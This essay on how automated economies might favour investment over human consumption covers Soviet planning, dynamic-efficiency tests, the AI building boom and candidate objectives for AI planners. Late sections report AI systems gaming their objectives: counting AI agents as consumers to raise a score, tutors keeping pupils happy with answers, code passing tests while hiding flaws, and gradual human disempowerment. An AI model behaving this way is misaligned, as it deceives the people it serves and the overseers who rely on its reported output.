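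Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that burns through the commons, using up the resources that allow fast growth and leaving the slow-burning ones. The colonists' strategy is much like a turnpike plan. They put everything into growth as long as an oasis grows faster than a seed loses value through delay, then spend almost everything they have accumulated on launching seeds. Unlike the planner who wants rations in period ten, they never reach a final date when anyone consumes the output.

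Hanson listed property rights, other coordination between colonies and slower second waves of colonists among the things he had left out. His conclusion also depends on many generations of selection. *Space races* replies that colonists who travel long distances at a time would go through only a few generations, which gives competition less opportunity to shape their behaviour. If the reachable territory is finite, a colony's ultimate purpose needn't slow its expansion, because colonists who want their descendants to live well can race as hard as everyone else and start consuming once there is nothing left to claim. This reply assumes that the colonists still have that purpose when the race ends, and that they can keep what they have claimed.

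*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. On Earth, most land already has an owner, and governments can tax and regulate what happens on it, so the wildfire is a poor model of the next few decades. It fits better where ownership is weak. Trammell and Patel mention that new technology may let large amounts of capital operate in international waters and in space.

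### Losing influence before losing wealth

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published in January 2025, explains how property and political rights could weaken. Zvi quotes its main claims at length in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, think and take part. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

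If machines become better at nearly everything, that need disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Firms that replace workers gain money, which they can use to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Managers and officials who resist lose their positions to those who don't. This can happen without a conspiracy, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually lose control of all resources, including those they need to survive.

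Zvi thinks the argument is even stronger than the paper claims. He adds that people will deliberately let AI systems act on their own, because systems that wait for human approval are slower and lose out. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen's objection to the paper wrongly assumes that people will always own and control each AI system.

The paper's mechanism is plausible, but the paper gives no rates, so nobody can use it to calculate how fast influence would disappear. Retired people are some evidence against it, since they produce little yet have great political weight in most democracies because they vote. But their states still need their children and grandchildren to work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody worked. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they have no concrete plan for stopping the process, and Zvi finds the remedies they list insufficient.

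### Managers who save on people's behalf

If machine-run firms gain by saving, people can have machines save for them. An AI system that manages a family's wealth can invest as skilfully as one that runs a firm. It can also hold down spending without forcing anyone to live badly, because the family's share of total wealth falls only if it keeps spending the same fraction of a rapidly growing fortune.

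Suppose the return is 59 percent and people start by spending 3 percent of their wealth. They then raise their spending by 20 percent a year, so after a decade they consume about seven times as much. Their wealth grows much faster than that, so the fraction they spend shrinks toward zero. Even if they continue forever, they end up only about 8 percent poorer than if they had consumed nothing. A human share of 10 percent would fall to about 9.3 percent and stay there. As long as returns are high, people can keep nearly all of their share of the economy and still become richer every year.

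This depends on the manager's loyalty and skill. If it diverted 2 percent of the family's wealth to its own ends every year, or lost as much to cleverer traders, a small human share would halve about every 35 years even if people spent nothing. The manager also helps only people who have something to invest, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Governments can give those people a share by taxing the owners, including machine-run firms. But capital can move. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax on capital. The investor keeps the existing machines there but puts all new investment into the other country. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade if the return is 5 percent, or after about eight months if it is 59 percent.

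A country that attracts capital with low taxes may soon outgrow countries that tax more, and those countries would then find it hard to pressure it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a lasting tax on capital would need international agreement, which will become harder to reach. A government that fears falling behind could also hold down its own people's consumption and invest the difference.

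## Economies that put investment before consumption

In 1928 the Soviet government began to hold down consumption to build up industry. That year Grigory Feldman, an engineering economist at Gosplan, the state planning agency, published a model of how such a policy could eventually raise consumption. The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis arrived at the same model independently in the 1950s, and India's government based its Second Five-Year Plan on it.

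### The Feldman–Mahalanobis model

The model splits the economy into a sector that makes capital goods and a sector that makes consumer goods. Machines can't move between sectors once installed, so this year's output of capital goods depends on the machines that sector already has. The planners therefore can't choose a saving rate directly, as Ramsey's planner does. They choose only the share λ of new machines that goes to the capital goods sector, and the rest go to the consumer goods sector.

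Suppose the economy makes 20 units of capital goods and 80 units of consumer goods a year. In both sectors, each unit of yearly output takes 3 units of capital, and nothing wears out. A unit of new capital then raises yearly output by a third of a unit, so investment grows at the rate λ/3. After t years,

investment = 20e^(λt/3)

consumption = 80 + 20 × (1 − λ)/λ × (e^(λt/3) − 1).

The table shows yearly consumption:

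| λ | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 110 | 160 | 242 | 378 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 103 | 165 | 334 | 795 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 for 3.8 years, then 0.47 | 80 | 97 | 211 | 460 | 1,001 |

With λ at 0.6, the consumer goods sector gets 8 new units of capital in the first year, compared with 14 when λ is 0.3. Consumption grows more slowly at first but overtakes the λ = 0.3 path after about nine years, when both have reached 150. Total consumption since the start takes about twelve and a half years to catch up. *Simple Equations of the Fel’dman Model* (2019) also allows for wear and tear. If capital wears out equally fast in both sectors, consumption is lower on both paths, but they still cross on the same date.

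With λ at 1, people consume 80 units a year forever. After 20 years the economy is 158 times its original size, and all the growth is in capital goods that make capital goods.

A λ of 1 can still be the right choice for a while. *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital* (Weitzman, 1971) describes the best plan for a planner who values consumption as Ramsey did. If the capital goods sector starts too small, all new capital goes there until the proportions are right, and then both sectors grow at the same rate. The last row of the table shows this plan for a discount rate of 10 percent and an η of 1.5. Output of capital goods rises from 20 to 70 in less than four years while consumption stays at 80, and then both grow at 15.6 percent a year. After about six and a half years, people consume more than they would have with λ at 0.3 from the start.

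Weitzman thinks the model exaggerates how firmly capital is tied to one sector. A railway can carry flour as easily as building materials, and a power station can supply electricity for sewing shoes or cutting metal. If the model includes a third sector for such shared inputs, planners can change the mix of output by redirecting fuel and transport. General-purpose robots would be even easier to redirect, so an automated economy could probably return to making consumer goods faster than the Soviet Union could.

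The model also leaves out foreign trade, which soon caused trouble in India. The country's currency reserves fell as imports rose, and the government revised its plan in 1958.

The model also leaves out labour, because it assumes there are always enough spare workers. Weitzman thinks this fairly describes the Soviet Union in the 1930s but notes that nobody expects a labour surplus to last forever. Full automation would remove this limitation, as it would for von Neumann's model.

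### Soviet industrialization

*The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) reports that investment rose from 8 percent of output in 1928 to over 20 percent in the mid-1930s. The share of capital goods used to make more capital goods, Feldman's λ, rose from 7 to 23 percent. Soviet planning was therefore far from the extreme cases in the table.

Consumption's share of Soviet spending fell as investment and government spending, much of it military, grew. Harrison's *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (2016) reports that household consumption fell from four fifths of national spending in 1913 to barely over half in 1940. Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth* also counts free schooling and health care as consumption, and reports that its share fell from 73 percent in 1928 to 64 percent in 1950 and 55 percent in 1980. By the early 1980s, defence took 15 to 17 percent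 of output.

Feldman and his colleagues argued that more heavy industry would eventually equip the factories that made consumer goods. Harrison doubts that Soviet leaders shared this aim. Lenin and Stalin usually spoke of overtaking the advanced countries in production and military power, which mattered far more to them than living standards.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet citizens consumed more by the end of the 1930s. Ofer reports that household consumption per head fell between 1928 and 1940, and that only schooling and health care grew. Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, finds that consumption per head rose by about a quarter. He adds up farm and factory output, using figures earlier researchers didn't have, instead of correcting household spending for inflation, which is difficult because prices changed so fast. Even in his account, most of the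 gain went to people who moved from villages to cities. Wages in most urban jobs bought less than before, but a factory worker in 1940 still lived much better than a peasant in 1928.

These averages also leave out the people who died. Famine killed millions between 1932 and 1934, after the state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain. Allen estimates that the country had about 2,000 calories per person per day in 1932, and he attributes the famine to how the state distributed food rather than to an absolute shortage.

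To find out which policies produced the growth, Allen simulated the economy with about fifty equations. He started with firms that hire only workers whose output is worth their wage, and added Soviet policies one at a time. The table gives GDP in 1939 in billions of 1937 rubles:

| Simulated economy | GDP in 1939 |
|---|---|
| Profit-seeking firms, λ of 0.07 | 241 |
| Profit-seeking firms, λ of 0.23 | 290 |
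| Output targets and easy credit added | 348 |
| Collective farms added | 365 |

Actual GDP was 201 billion in 1928 and 345 billion in 1939. Collectivization, the policy that cost the most lives, adds only about 5 percent in the simulation. The simulation without it comes closer to what happened. Allen finds that the higher λ had raised consumption per head by 1940, as Feldman had predicted.

That last result is weaker than it looks because Allen based his equations on Feldman's model, which partly builds in the payoff from making machines first. Investment and consumption could also rise together because millions of farm workers had been producing little. Factories with output targets and easy credit hired them even when their work was worth less than their pay.

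*The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2014) uses a standard growth model to examine what had kept workers on the land. It compares what an extra worker would add in industry and in farming, and attributes the gap to problems in consumer markets, production and the labour market. Before the First World War, the combined obstacles to moving workers into industry were equivalent to a tax of 1,050 percent. Most of the gap arose because factory workers produced far more than they were paid, which suggests that monopolies were limiting output.

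Soviet planners narrowed this gap, and about 30 percent of the labour force left farming in twelve years. But productivity in both sectors was below its pre-war trend almost every year. Cheremukhin and colleagues calculate that if the production gap alone had disappeared and every other obstacle had stayed as it was in 1913, manufacturing output would have been at least a third higher than under Soviet rule. They also find no support for the "Big Push", the theory that coordinated investment can lift a poor economy to a permanently more productive state.

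This disagrees with Allen less than it might seem. Both accounts give output targets an important role, since a factory under orders to produce more can't restrict output to keep prices high. Low productivity counts against the Big Push but not against Feldman's arithmetic, which doesn't require productivity to rise. The accounts differ mainly over the alternative. Allen thinks that without the revolution Russia would probably have stagnated like much of Latin America, whereas Cheremukhin and colleagues show how much it could have gained by breaking up its monopolies, though not that any Russian government would have done so.

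For an automated economy, the way Soviet growth ended may matter more than the way it began. Allen gives these yearly growth rates, in percent:

| | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labour | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Output | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Capital grew faster than output throughout, so the country had to invest a rising share of output to keep its capital growing at the same rate. Ofer reports that fixed investment, measured in constant prices, rose from 14 percent of output in 1950 to 33 percent in 1980. Consumption per head still grew quickly for almost three decades after 1950, and Ofer calls the change in living standards a revolution. By the early 1980s, growth in consumption per head had slowed to about 1 percent a year.

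Weitzman estimated in 1970 that Soviet machines were poor substitutes for workers, which could explain why growth slowed. Once everybody had a job, extra machines would have added little because nobody was free to run them. Allen instead blames terrible investment decisions and the diversion of research to the military. Full automation would remove the labor shortage Weitzman described but not the bad decisions Allen describes, since planners could still waste robots on bad projects, as the Soviet Union wasted steel. The Soviet slowdown is therefore good evidence that high investment alone doesn't guarantee growth, but not that an automated economy would run into diminishing returns.

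### Testing for over-accumulation

An economy with workers over-accumulates if its capital stays above the golden rule level. Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989), in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, devised a test for this that needs only national accounts. The test compares investment with capital income, which is the output left after paying workers. If capital income clearly exceeds investment every year, the economy isn't over-accumulating, but if capital income is clearly below investment every year, the economy is over-accumulating.

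Suppose a country invests $100 billion every year in capital that lasts one year and earns $80 billion. If people consume $1 billion more this year and invest $1 billion less, next year's output is $0.8 billion lower. They can still consume as much as planned by cutting investment by $0.8 billion that year, $0.64 billion the year after, and so on. The cuts shrink toward zero, and nobody ever has to consume less to make up for the extra consumption. If capital earned $120 billion instead, the cuts would grow to $1.2 billion, then $1.44 billion, until nothing was left to invest.

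Abel and colleagues found that the United States passed the test easily, with capital income exceeding investment by more than 8 percent of national product in every year from 1929 to 1985. In 1985, capital earned 28 percent of national product and investment took 16.5 percent. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan also passed in every year from 1960 to 1984. Japan invested 28 percent of its national product in 1984, but its capital earned 38 percent.

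Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, applied the same test to newer data and reached the opposite conclusion. He first corrected for the income of self-employed people, which comes from both their work and their equipment. He found that the American accounts Abel and colleagues used had missed some of this income and so credited too much to capital. He also subtracted rent on land, which counts as capital income even though investment did not produce the land. Abel and colleagues had land rents only for America, at around 5 percent of national income. Geerolf puts Japan's at about 17 percent of GDP. Subtracting that from the 1984 figures would turn Japan's surplus of 9.4 percent into a shortfall of almost 8 percent.

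After these corrections, no advanced economy clearly passes, and Japan and South Korea clearly fail. Most of the others meet neither the condition for passing nor the condition for failing, so the test is inconclusive for them. Australia and Canada would also fail if a small part of their companies' profits came from market power. In an unfinished later draft of *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, Geerolf (2019) even suggests that an extra dollar of capital might add nothing to output.

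Geerolf's treatment of land is an improvement, because the test concerns what investment earns and American land rents are a poor guide to rents in crowded Japan. But the result depends on how profits divide into returns on machines, rent, wages and monopoly gains, and accounts don't record that split directly. Abel and colleagues also point out that the test strictly requires knowing the whole future.

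China is the largest economy today that puts investment first. In recent years it has invested about 40 percent of its GDP. Household consumption has also been about 40 percent of GDP, compared with about 68 percent in the United States. High investment looked justified at first. The economists Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated in 2006 that capital in China had been earning roughly 20 percent a year since 1998.

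China's returns on investment look worse now. When its economy grew by 10 percent a year, investing 40 percent of GDP meant spending 4 yuan for each extra yuan of yearly output. At today's growth of around 5 percent, the same investment rate means spending 8 yuan. This is a crude measure, since some of the money replaces old capital and some pays for housing and railways that people will use for decades. By the test of Abel and colleagues, this much investment is justified only if China's capital earns more than 40 percent of GDP after subtracting land rents and monopoly profits. Japan's capital earned 38 percent in 1984 before those subtractions. China may therefore be investing too much, but these figures don't prove it.

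Under full automation, the test would protect people as little as the Phelps–Koopmans theorem does. Abel and colleagues show that capital income minus investment equals consumption minus wages. Without wages, an economy would pass the test by consuming any steady share of its output, however small, as long as the return on machines didn't fall toward zero. The evidence from Japan and China concerns economies where growing capital eventually runs short of workers, so it can't show how much an automated economy should invest.

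### The AI building boom

AI companies now invest enough to affect other buyers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, equivalent to about 7 percent of the $5.4 trillion in American private investment that year. The comparison is rough, because some of the money went abroad or had little to do with AI, and other companies were building too. The share has probably risen since, because spending on information processing equipment outpaced other business investment in the third quarter of 2026.

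Data centres, phones and computers all need memory chips. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) covers a forecast by the market research firm IDC, which estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments of both phones and computers to fall by about 14 percent. People who buy cheap phones are likely to lose most. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for less than $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Part of the rise in the average price may reflect the disappearance of these models.

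AI companies outbid phone makers for memory to put in data centres, much as Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers in an industrial explosion. The shortage of memory for phones shows that investment can take goods away from consumers through prices alone, without anyone deciding that it should, even while total consumer spending is rising.

AI companies sell their services to people and to firms that mostly serve people, and their investors expect those sales to grow, so their spending on data centres isn't production for its own sake. Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron firms, by contrast, sell only to each other. If the customers don't appear, AI companies will have trouble financing more data centres. High memory prices also give chip makers a reason to build more factories, which would ease the memory shortage for phone buyers too.

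Clearer evidence would be data centres using most of their computing power to design more data centres and run their production, while the consumption share keeps falling even after suppliers have had time to expand. Even that could be the first phase of Weitzman's plan, in which consumption catches up later. But Weitzman's planner switches to consumer goods because the planner values consumption. AI companies would switch only if consumers could outbid other firms for the output, which under full automation would depend on what people owned.

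## Choosing what an automated economy should maximize

Anyone who put AI systems in charge of production would have to give them an objective, as Weitzman gave his planner. Koopmans's advice in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences volume was to test an objective before adopting it, and for the workerless machine economy we can work out the plan that each one leads to. Each machine can build half of another machine or make one ration per period. The table shows what four planners would do with one machine and ten periods:

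| Objective | Plan | Rations over ten periods | Machines at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | Build machines for nine periods, then do either | 0 to 38 | 38 to 58 |
| Machines at the final date | Build machines throughout | 0 | 58 |
| Discounted consumption | 30% of machines make rations | 16 | 20 |
| Consumption at market prices, one period at a time | All machines make rations | 10 | 1 |

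The third planner has logarithmic utility, gives each period 90 percent of the weight of the one before, and plans without a final date.

If a machine costs $1,000 and a ration costs $500, each machine adds $500 to GDP per period whether it makes machines or food. A planner maximizing only the current period's GDP would therefore have no reason to prefer one over the other. But a planner maximizing GDP over ten periods would act exactly like the planner who wants only machines until the last period. Half a machine built in the first period multiplies and adds about $18,700 to GDP over the next nine, which she would lose by making a $500 ration instead.

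The fourth planner makes the opposite mistake and never builds anything. Her objective comes from a recent proposal for keeping automated production tied to what people buy.

### Prices that start with consumers

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) considers an economy with no human workers or managers. The economy's objective is to maximize consumption, with each good weighted by its market price, so people steer production through their purchases. Consumers never directly buy some goods, such as engines that go only into cars. McAllester gives these goods a price of zero in the objective, so an AI system can't raise its score just by making more engines.

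But people can't have cars without engines, so the planner needs some other way to value engines. In 1939, the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich found one while developing linear programming, a method for getting the most out of limited resources. He gave goods used in production what he called "objectively determined valuations", now known as shadow prices. Gardner (1990) notes in *L. V. Kantorovich* that Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel Prize with Kantorovich, also became known for showing that an optimal plan implies a set of prices.

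Suppose an economy has a fixed number of robots. An engine takes two robot-days to make, a car takes one engine and three more robot-days, and a food parcel takes one robot-day. People pay $500 for a car and $100 for a food parcel. A robot-day is then worth $100, because a robot could spend it making a food parcel. An engine is worth $200, and a car costs $200 for the engine plus $300 for the additional robot-days, which equals its price. All three processes break even. If people became willing to pay $600 for a car, each car would earn a $100 profit, and the planner would move robots from food to cars until the prices of cars and food adjusted enough to eliminate the profit.

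McAllester proves the general result. Let each process k run at the rate zₖ. At a rate of one, it uses the quantity Inₖᵢ of good i and produces Outₖᵢ. The net output of good i, including any natural supply, is

xᵢ = Endowmentᵢ + Σₖ zₖ(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ),

and it can't be negative. Let pᵢ be the price consumers pay and λᵢ the shadow price. Goods that consumers buy have only a market price, and goods used up entirely in production have only a shadow price. A plan is optimal, in the sense that no small feasible change would increase consumption at current prices, if and only if there are shadow prices for which

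Σᵢ (pᵢ + λᵢ)(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ) = 0 for every active process k,

and the same sum is zero or negative for every idle process. Active processes break even, and no idle process could make a profit.

These rules resemble von Neumann's, except that all value comes from what consumers buy. Suppose coal and iron firms use up all their own output and occupy land that could grow food. When we add up their accounts, the sales of coal and iron cancel out and only the cost of the land remains. The firms can't all break even, whatever the shadow prices, so the optimal plan doesn't include them. The proposal's most useful feature is that it excludes industries that serve only one another without anyone having to list them.

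McAllester concludes that central planning of this kind is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking agents. The equivalence holds for the prices at the optimum, but the theorem doesn't show that agents would find them. McAllester acknowledges that a real economy would have to move toward the optimum in small steps, with profits and losses along the way, and that the planner would have to keep measuring prices because they change with output. The condition also covers only small changes at current prices, so a plan can satisfy it and still be far from the best one. For example, an engine that boat owners would gladly buy isn't counted until somebody offers it to them.

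The total value of sales can't serve as the score either. If households spend a fixed income, their purchases always add up to that income, whatever the economy makes. McAllester's condition avoids this problem by holding prices fixed when it compares small changes. An AI system that maximized revenue from food might earn more by making food scarce.

The result is also static, so it doesn't determine how much to invest. In the machine economy, no consumer buys a new machine and no process uses it until the next period, so its price and shadow price are both zero in the current period. A planner who applied the condition one period at a time would use every machine to make rations, and people would get one ration per period forever.

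Economists usually treat a ration next year as a different good from a ration today. A machine then has a shadow price because it will make later rations. But somebody has to price those rations, and people who haven't been born can't bid for them. Market prices can therefore help a planner choose between cars and food, but not between food now and food later. The Nobel Foundation's *Award ceremony speech* (1975) similarly described the division of income between consumption and investment as a judgement about welfare between generations.

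### Counting investment only for later consumption

Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, showed how an economy's accounts could include investment and still measure consumption. Net national product leaves out the investment that merely replaces worn-out capital. It is

Y = C + P × I,

where C is consumption, I is net investment, and P is the price of investment goods in units of consumption. Under certain conditions, Y equals the constant amount of consumption that would be worth as much, at the economy's interest rate, as everything people will actually consume from now on. Weitzman and Löfgren (1997), in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable*, describe a comprehensive version of the measure, which also subtracts the depletion of natural resources, as an exact measure of the economy's future power to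 consume.

In the machine economy, a machine costs two rations and the interest rate is 50 percent per period. If the first machine spends a fifth of its time making rations and the rest building machines, the economy produces 0.2 rations and 0.4 machines, so its net product is 0.2 + 2 × 0.4, or one ration. If a fifth of the machines always make rations, people's consumption grows by 40 percent per period. At an interest rate of 50 percent, that stream is worth two rations today, the same as one ration per period forever, so net product correctly measures people's future consumption here.

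Now suppose the economy makes 0.2 rations in every period and uses all its other machines to build more machines. Its net product in the first period is again one ration, but the present value of all present and future consumption is only 0.4 rations. The other 1.6 rations of value stay in machines that never feed anyone. Weitzman and Löfgren's conditions rule this out because they require the present value of the capital stock to shrink toward zero over time, and here it never falls below 1.6 rations. Net product therefore measures consumption only if the machines will eventually serve people, and nobody can tell that from one year's accounts.

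A planner could correct for this by valuing each new machine only at the rations it will help make under her plan. A machine that never adds to anyone's consumption would then be worth nothing, and the second economy's net product would be 0.2 rations.

Net product is still a better guide than GDP. GDP includes the goods that replace worn-out machines, and cheap, short-lived machines suit fast growth. If an automated economy makes $100 of goods in a year and $60 of them replace machines that wore out that year, its GDP is $100 and its net product is $40. *Productivity versus welfare* (2002), a Bank of England working paper, examined this problem when shorter-lived assets were already becoming more common. It recommended GDP for measuring output, and net product adjusted by consumer prices for measuring welfare.

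Technological progress is the main thing missing from the basic theory. Weitzman and Löfgren estimate that progress that makes workers more productive raises America's true figure about 41 percent above its net product. Their correction disappears when capital earns all the income, since no workers are left to become more productive. Improvements to machines, however, would need their own correction.

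Other economists claim less for net product. *Green National Accounts* returns to Erik Lindahl's 1933 interpretation, in which net product is the most that people can consume without reducing the economy's wealth, and concludes that later work has added nothing of practical importance. For one machine, Lindahl's limit is one ration per period. The limit is a sensible guard against running down wealth, but it doesn't stop a planner from setting consumption to zero. Net product can also be measured in units of wellbeing, which could allow for η. *Linearised Hamiltonian as comprehensive NDP* doubts that this version is much use in practice, because it requires every value to be in units of utility instead of consumption.

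### A minimum ration or a minimum share

A simpler approach is to leave the objective alone and restrict the plan. Suppose the planner wants only machines but has to follow a rule about rations. The table shows the machine economy after ten periods, starting from one machine:

| Rule | Rations per period at the start | Rations per period after ten periods | Machines making rations | Total machines |
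|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 57.7 |
| At least 0.2 rations | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 46.3 |
| At least 0.2 rations, rising by 20% per period | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.1% | 40.5 |
| At least 20% of machines make rations | 0.2 | 5.8 | 20% | 28.9 |

With the fixed minimum, the planner never provides more than 0.2 rations, because each extra ration would mean building half a machine fewer. The share of machines that serve people falls from 20 percent to 0.4 percent, even though she follows the rule. If the number of people doubled, each would get half as much, so a real rule would need to set the minimum per person. It would also need to specify goods rather than dollars, because a minimum income in dollars would buy less and less food if firms bid up the rent on farmland.

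A planner who cares about consumption may also give people only the minimum for a while. *An Arbitrarily Precise Global Closed Form Approximation for the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Roulleau-Pasdeloup, 2026) studies an ordinary economy with workers and diminishing returns, where consumption cannot fall below a subsistence level. If the economy starts with too little capital, the best plan keeps everyone exactly at subsistence until capital reaches a certain level, then lets consumption rise.

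The share rule gives people 5.8 rations after ten periods, 29 times as many as the fixed minimum, but it permanently slows growth. The fixed minimum leaves the economy with about a fifth fewer machines than it would otherwise have, and this shortfall stays the same over time. Under the share rule, the shortfall grows from half after ten periods to about 87 percent after thirty. A government that fears a faster-growing rival would find the share rule much harder to keep than the fixed minimum.

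After ten periods, an economy with the fixed minimum has 60 percent more machines than one with the share rule. If it then put a fifth of them to making rations, people would get 9.3 rations instead of the 5.8 they would get under the share rule, and within three periods they would have made up for all the rations they had missed. But the fixed minimum gives the planner no reason to do this. The rising minimum is a reasonable compromise. It raises people's rations sixfold in ten periods and never reduces the number of machines by more than a third. It works only while the economy can grow at least as fast as the minimum, so someone would have to revise it when land or ore ran short.

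### Meeting an objective in name only

All these rules rely on someone being able to tell what counts as human consumption. Suppose a company lets its AI agents hold accounts and registers them as customers. Before this change, the computing power that keeps the agents running was an intermediate good, with no price in McAllester's objective. Once the agents count as consumers, the objective includes that computing power at its market price, and the planner can raise her score by producing more of it. The share rule would fail in the same way if "rations" included electricity for robots.

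Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, tries to prevent this by deciding in advance whose wellbeing counts. Perrier builds on the first welfare theorem, by which, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem assumes that consumers are people with preferences of their own. The paper sorts AI systems into tools, delegates that act for someone else, self-directed agents, and beings whose welfare matters, for instance because they are conscious. The wellbeing of tools and delegates doesn't count, and whatever a delegate uses is attributed to the person it serves. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system has a welfare of its own. The theorem still holds with these additions, but an outcome that is efficient under one classification may be inefficient under another, so whoever draws up the classification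 has great influence over what the economy makes.

Delegates can also distort prices when they buy for real people. Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI shopper may misunderstand its owner's preferences. The owner then gets the wrong goods, and if enough shoppers make similar mistakes, prices stop reflecting what people want. The effect on prices would be negligible if every buyer were small and the mistakes were independent and averaged out, but that is unlikely if millions of people use the same model or if sellers learn to manipulate it.

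AI systems could also change what people want. In the earlier example, an advertising campaign that raised the price of a car from $500 to $600 would move robots from food to cars. McAllester's condition treats a persuaded buyer like any other. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, and Perrier argues that satisfying such wants is worth less to people than satisfying those they formed themselves. A second paper with the same main title as Perrier's, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), argues that the standard approach of redistributing income and leaving the rest to markets may fail when AI systems can alter preferences. Separating manufactured wants from genuine ones is difficult, though, since people have always learned what they like from others. Limits on what the planner may spend on persuasion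 would be easier to enforce than a judgement about every purchase.

A price-weighted objective counts even genuine wants unequally. If a rich owner will pay $200 to treat a cat and a poor parent can pay only $100 to treat a child, it ranks the cat's treatment above the child's. McAllester acknowledges the problem and sets it aside, noting that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. A planner could instead weight each purchase by what a dollar is worth to the buyer. With η at 1, a dollar from someone with a tenth of another buyer's income would count ten times as much. Without such a correction, concentrated ownership would make the objective nearly useless. If one family received 99 percent of all income, an economy that followed consumers' purchases perfectly would work almost entirely for that family.

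### Output that nobody has checked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a danger that remains even if the planner has counted the right people. As computing gets cheaper, AI can do more work at little cost, but people still need time to check whether the work is any good. Firms have an incentive to use unchecked work when the savings are theirs and others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues write the amount of bad work that slips through as

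X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of work that AI does, s is the share people can verify, and τ measures how well the AI systems follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose AI does 1,000 units of work, people can verify 40 percent of it, and τ is 0.9. Then 60 units are bad. If AI does ten times as much work and people can verify only 10 percent, bad work rises to 900 units. If τ also slips to 0.7, it reaches 2,700, more than a quarter of the total.

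Catalini and colleagues call this "counterfeit utility", because it looks like useful output until it fails. One of their examples is an AI tutor that keeps pupils happy by giving them the answers, so satisfaction scores rise while the pupils learn less. Another is software that passes every test but contains a hidden weakness. Producing such work uses resources that could have gone to consumption or useful investment. In the extreme case, which they call a "Hollow Economy", measured GDP soars while people have less and less that is useful to them. Using AI to check AI may make matters worse, since a checker trained like the system it examines is likely to miss the same errors.

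The mechanism is plausible, but Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how large the loss would be. It should also vary widely between goods. A hungry person knows at once if a ration is missing, whereas parents may need years to discover that a school has taught their children little. Rules about food, housing and electricity would therefore be harder to satisfy with counterfeits than rules about education or financial advice. Catalini and colleagues don't regard the Hollow Economy as inevitable. In their model, output can grow fast enough to pay for both the machines and a large rise in human consumption if people invest enough in checking.

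They also show how much the verdict depends on whose consumption counts. Their measure of welfare adds the value of the resources that AI systems use for their own ends, with a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, AI is only a tool and those resources are a loss. At 1, AI systems are humanity's successors, and human consumption could fall to zero without reducing welfare, as long as the AI systems got enough value from the resources they used. Letting an AI system choose this weight therefore also lets it decide whether human consumption has to continue.

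### Dropping growth as a goal

Post-growth economists argue that rich countries should aim for wellbeing, fairness and a healthy environment instead of GDP growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They would drop GDP growth as a goal in rich countries because economic activity uses energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and growth has been slowing anyway. They also warn that if an advanced AI system learned to pursue endless growth, it might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

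They propose satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They use the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth, as a guide. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need, and its outer ring marks the most the planet can sustain. They would enforce the outer limit by capping resource use, including the energy data centres use.

The turnpike theorem supports part of this case, since a planner with a limited target needn't expand at the maximal rate. But that planner might still build an enormous reserve of machines to be almost certain of meeting everyone's needs, which is a good reason to have the cap as well as the target.

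A cap on machines can improve the outcome even when the objective is bad. Suppose the machine economy may have no more than ten machines. A planner who maximizes GDP reaches the limit by the seventh period, and then the only useful thing left to make is food, at ten rations per period. She could instead keep scrapping and replacing machines, which would add just as much to GDP, but she would have no reason to do so if she maximized net product. Under either objective, people could go hungry for several periods before she reached the cap, so they would also need a minimum ration.

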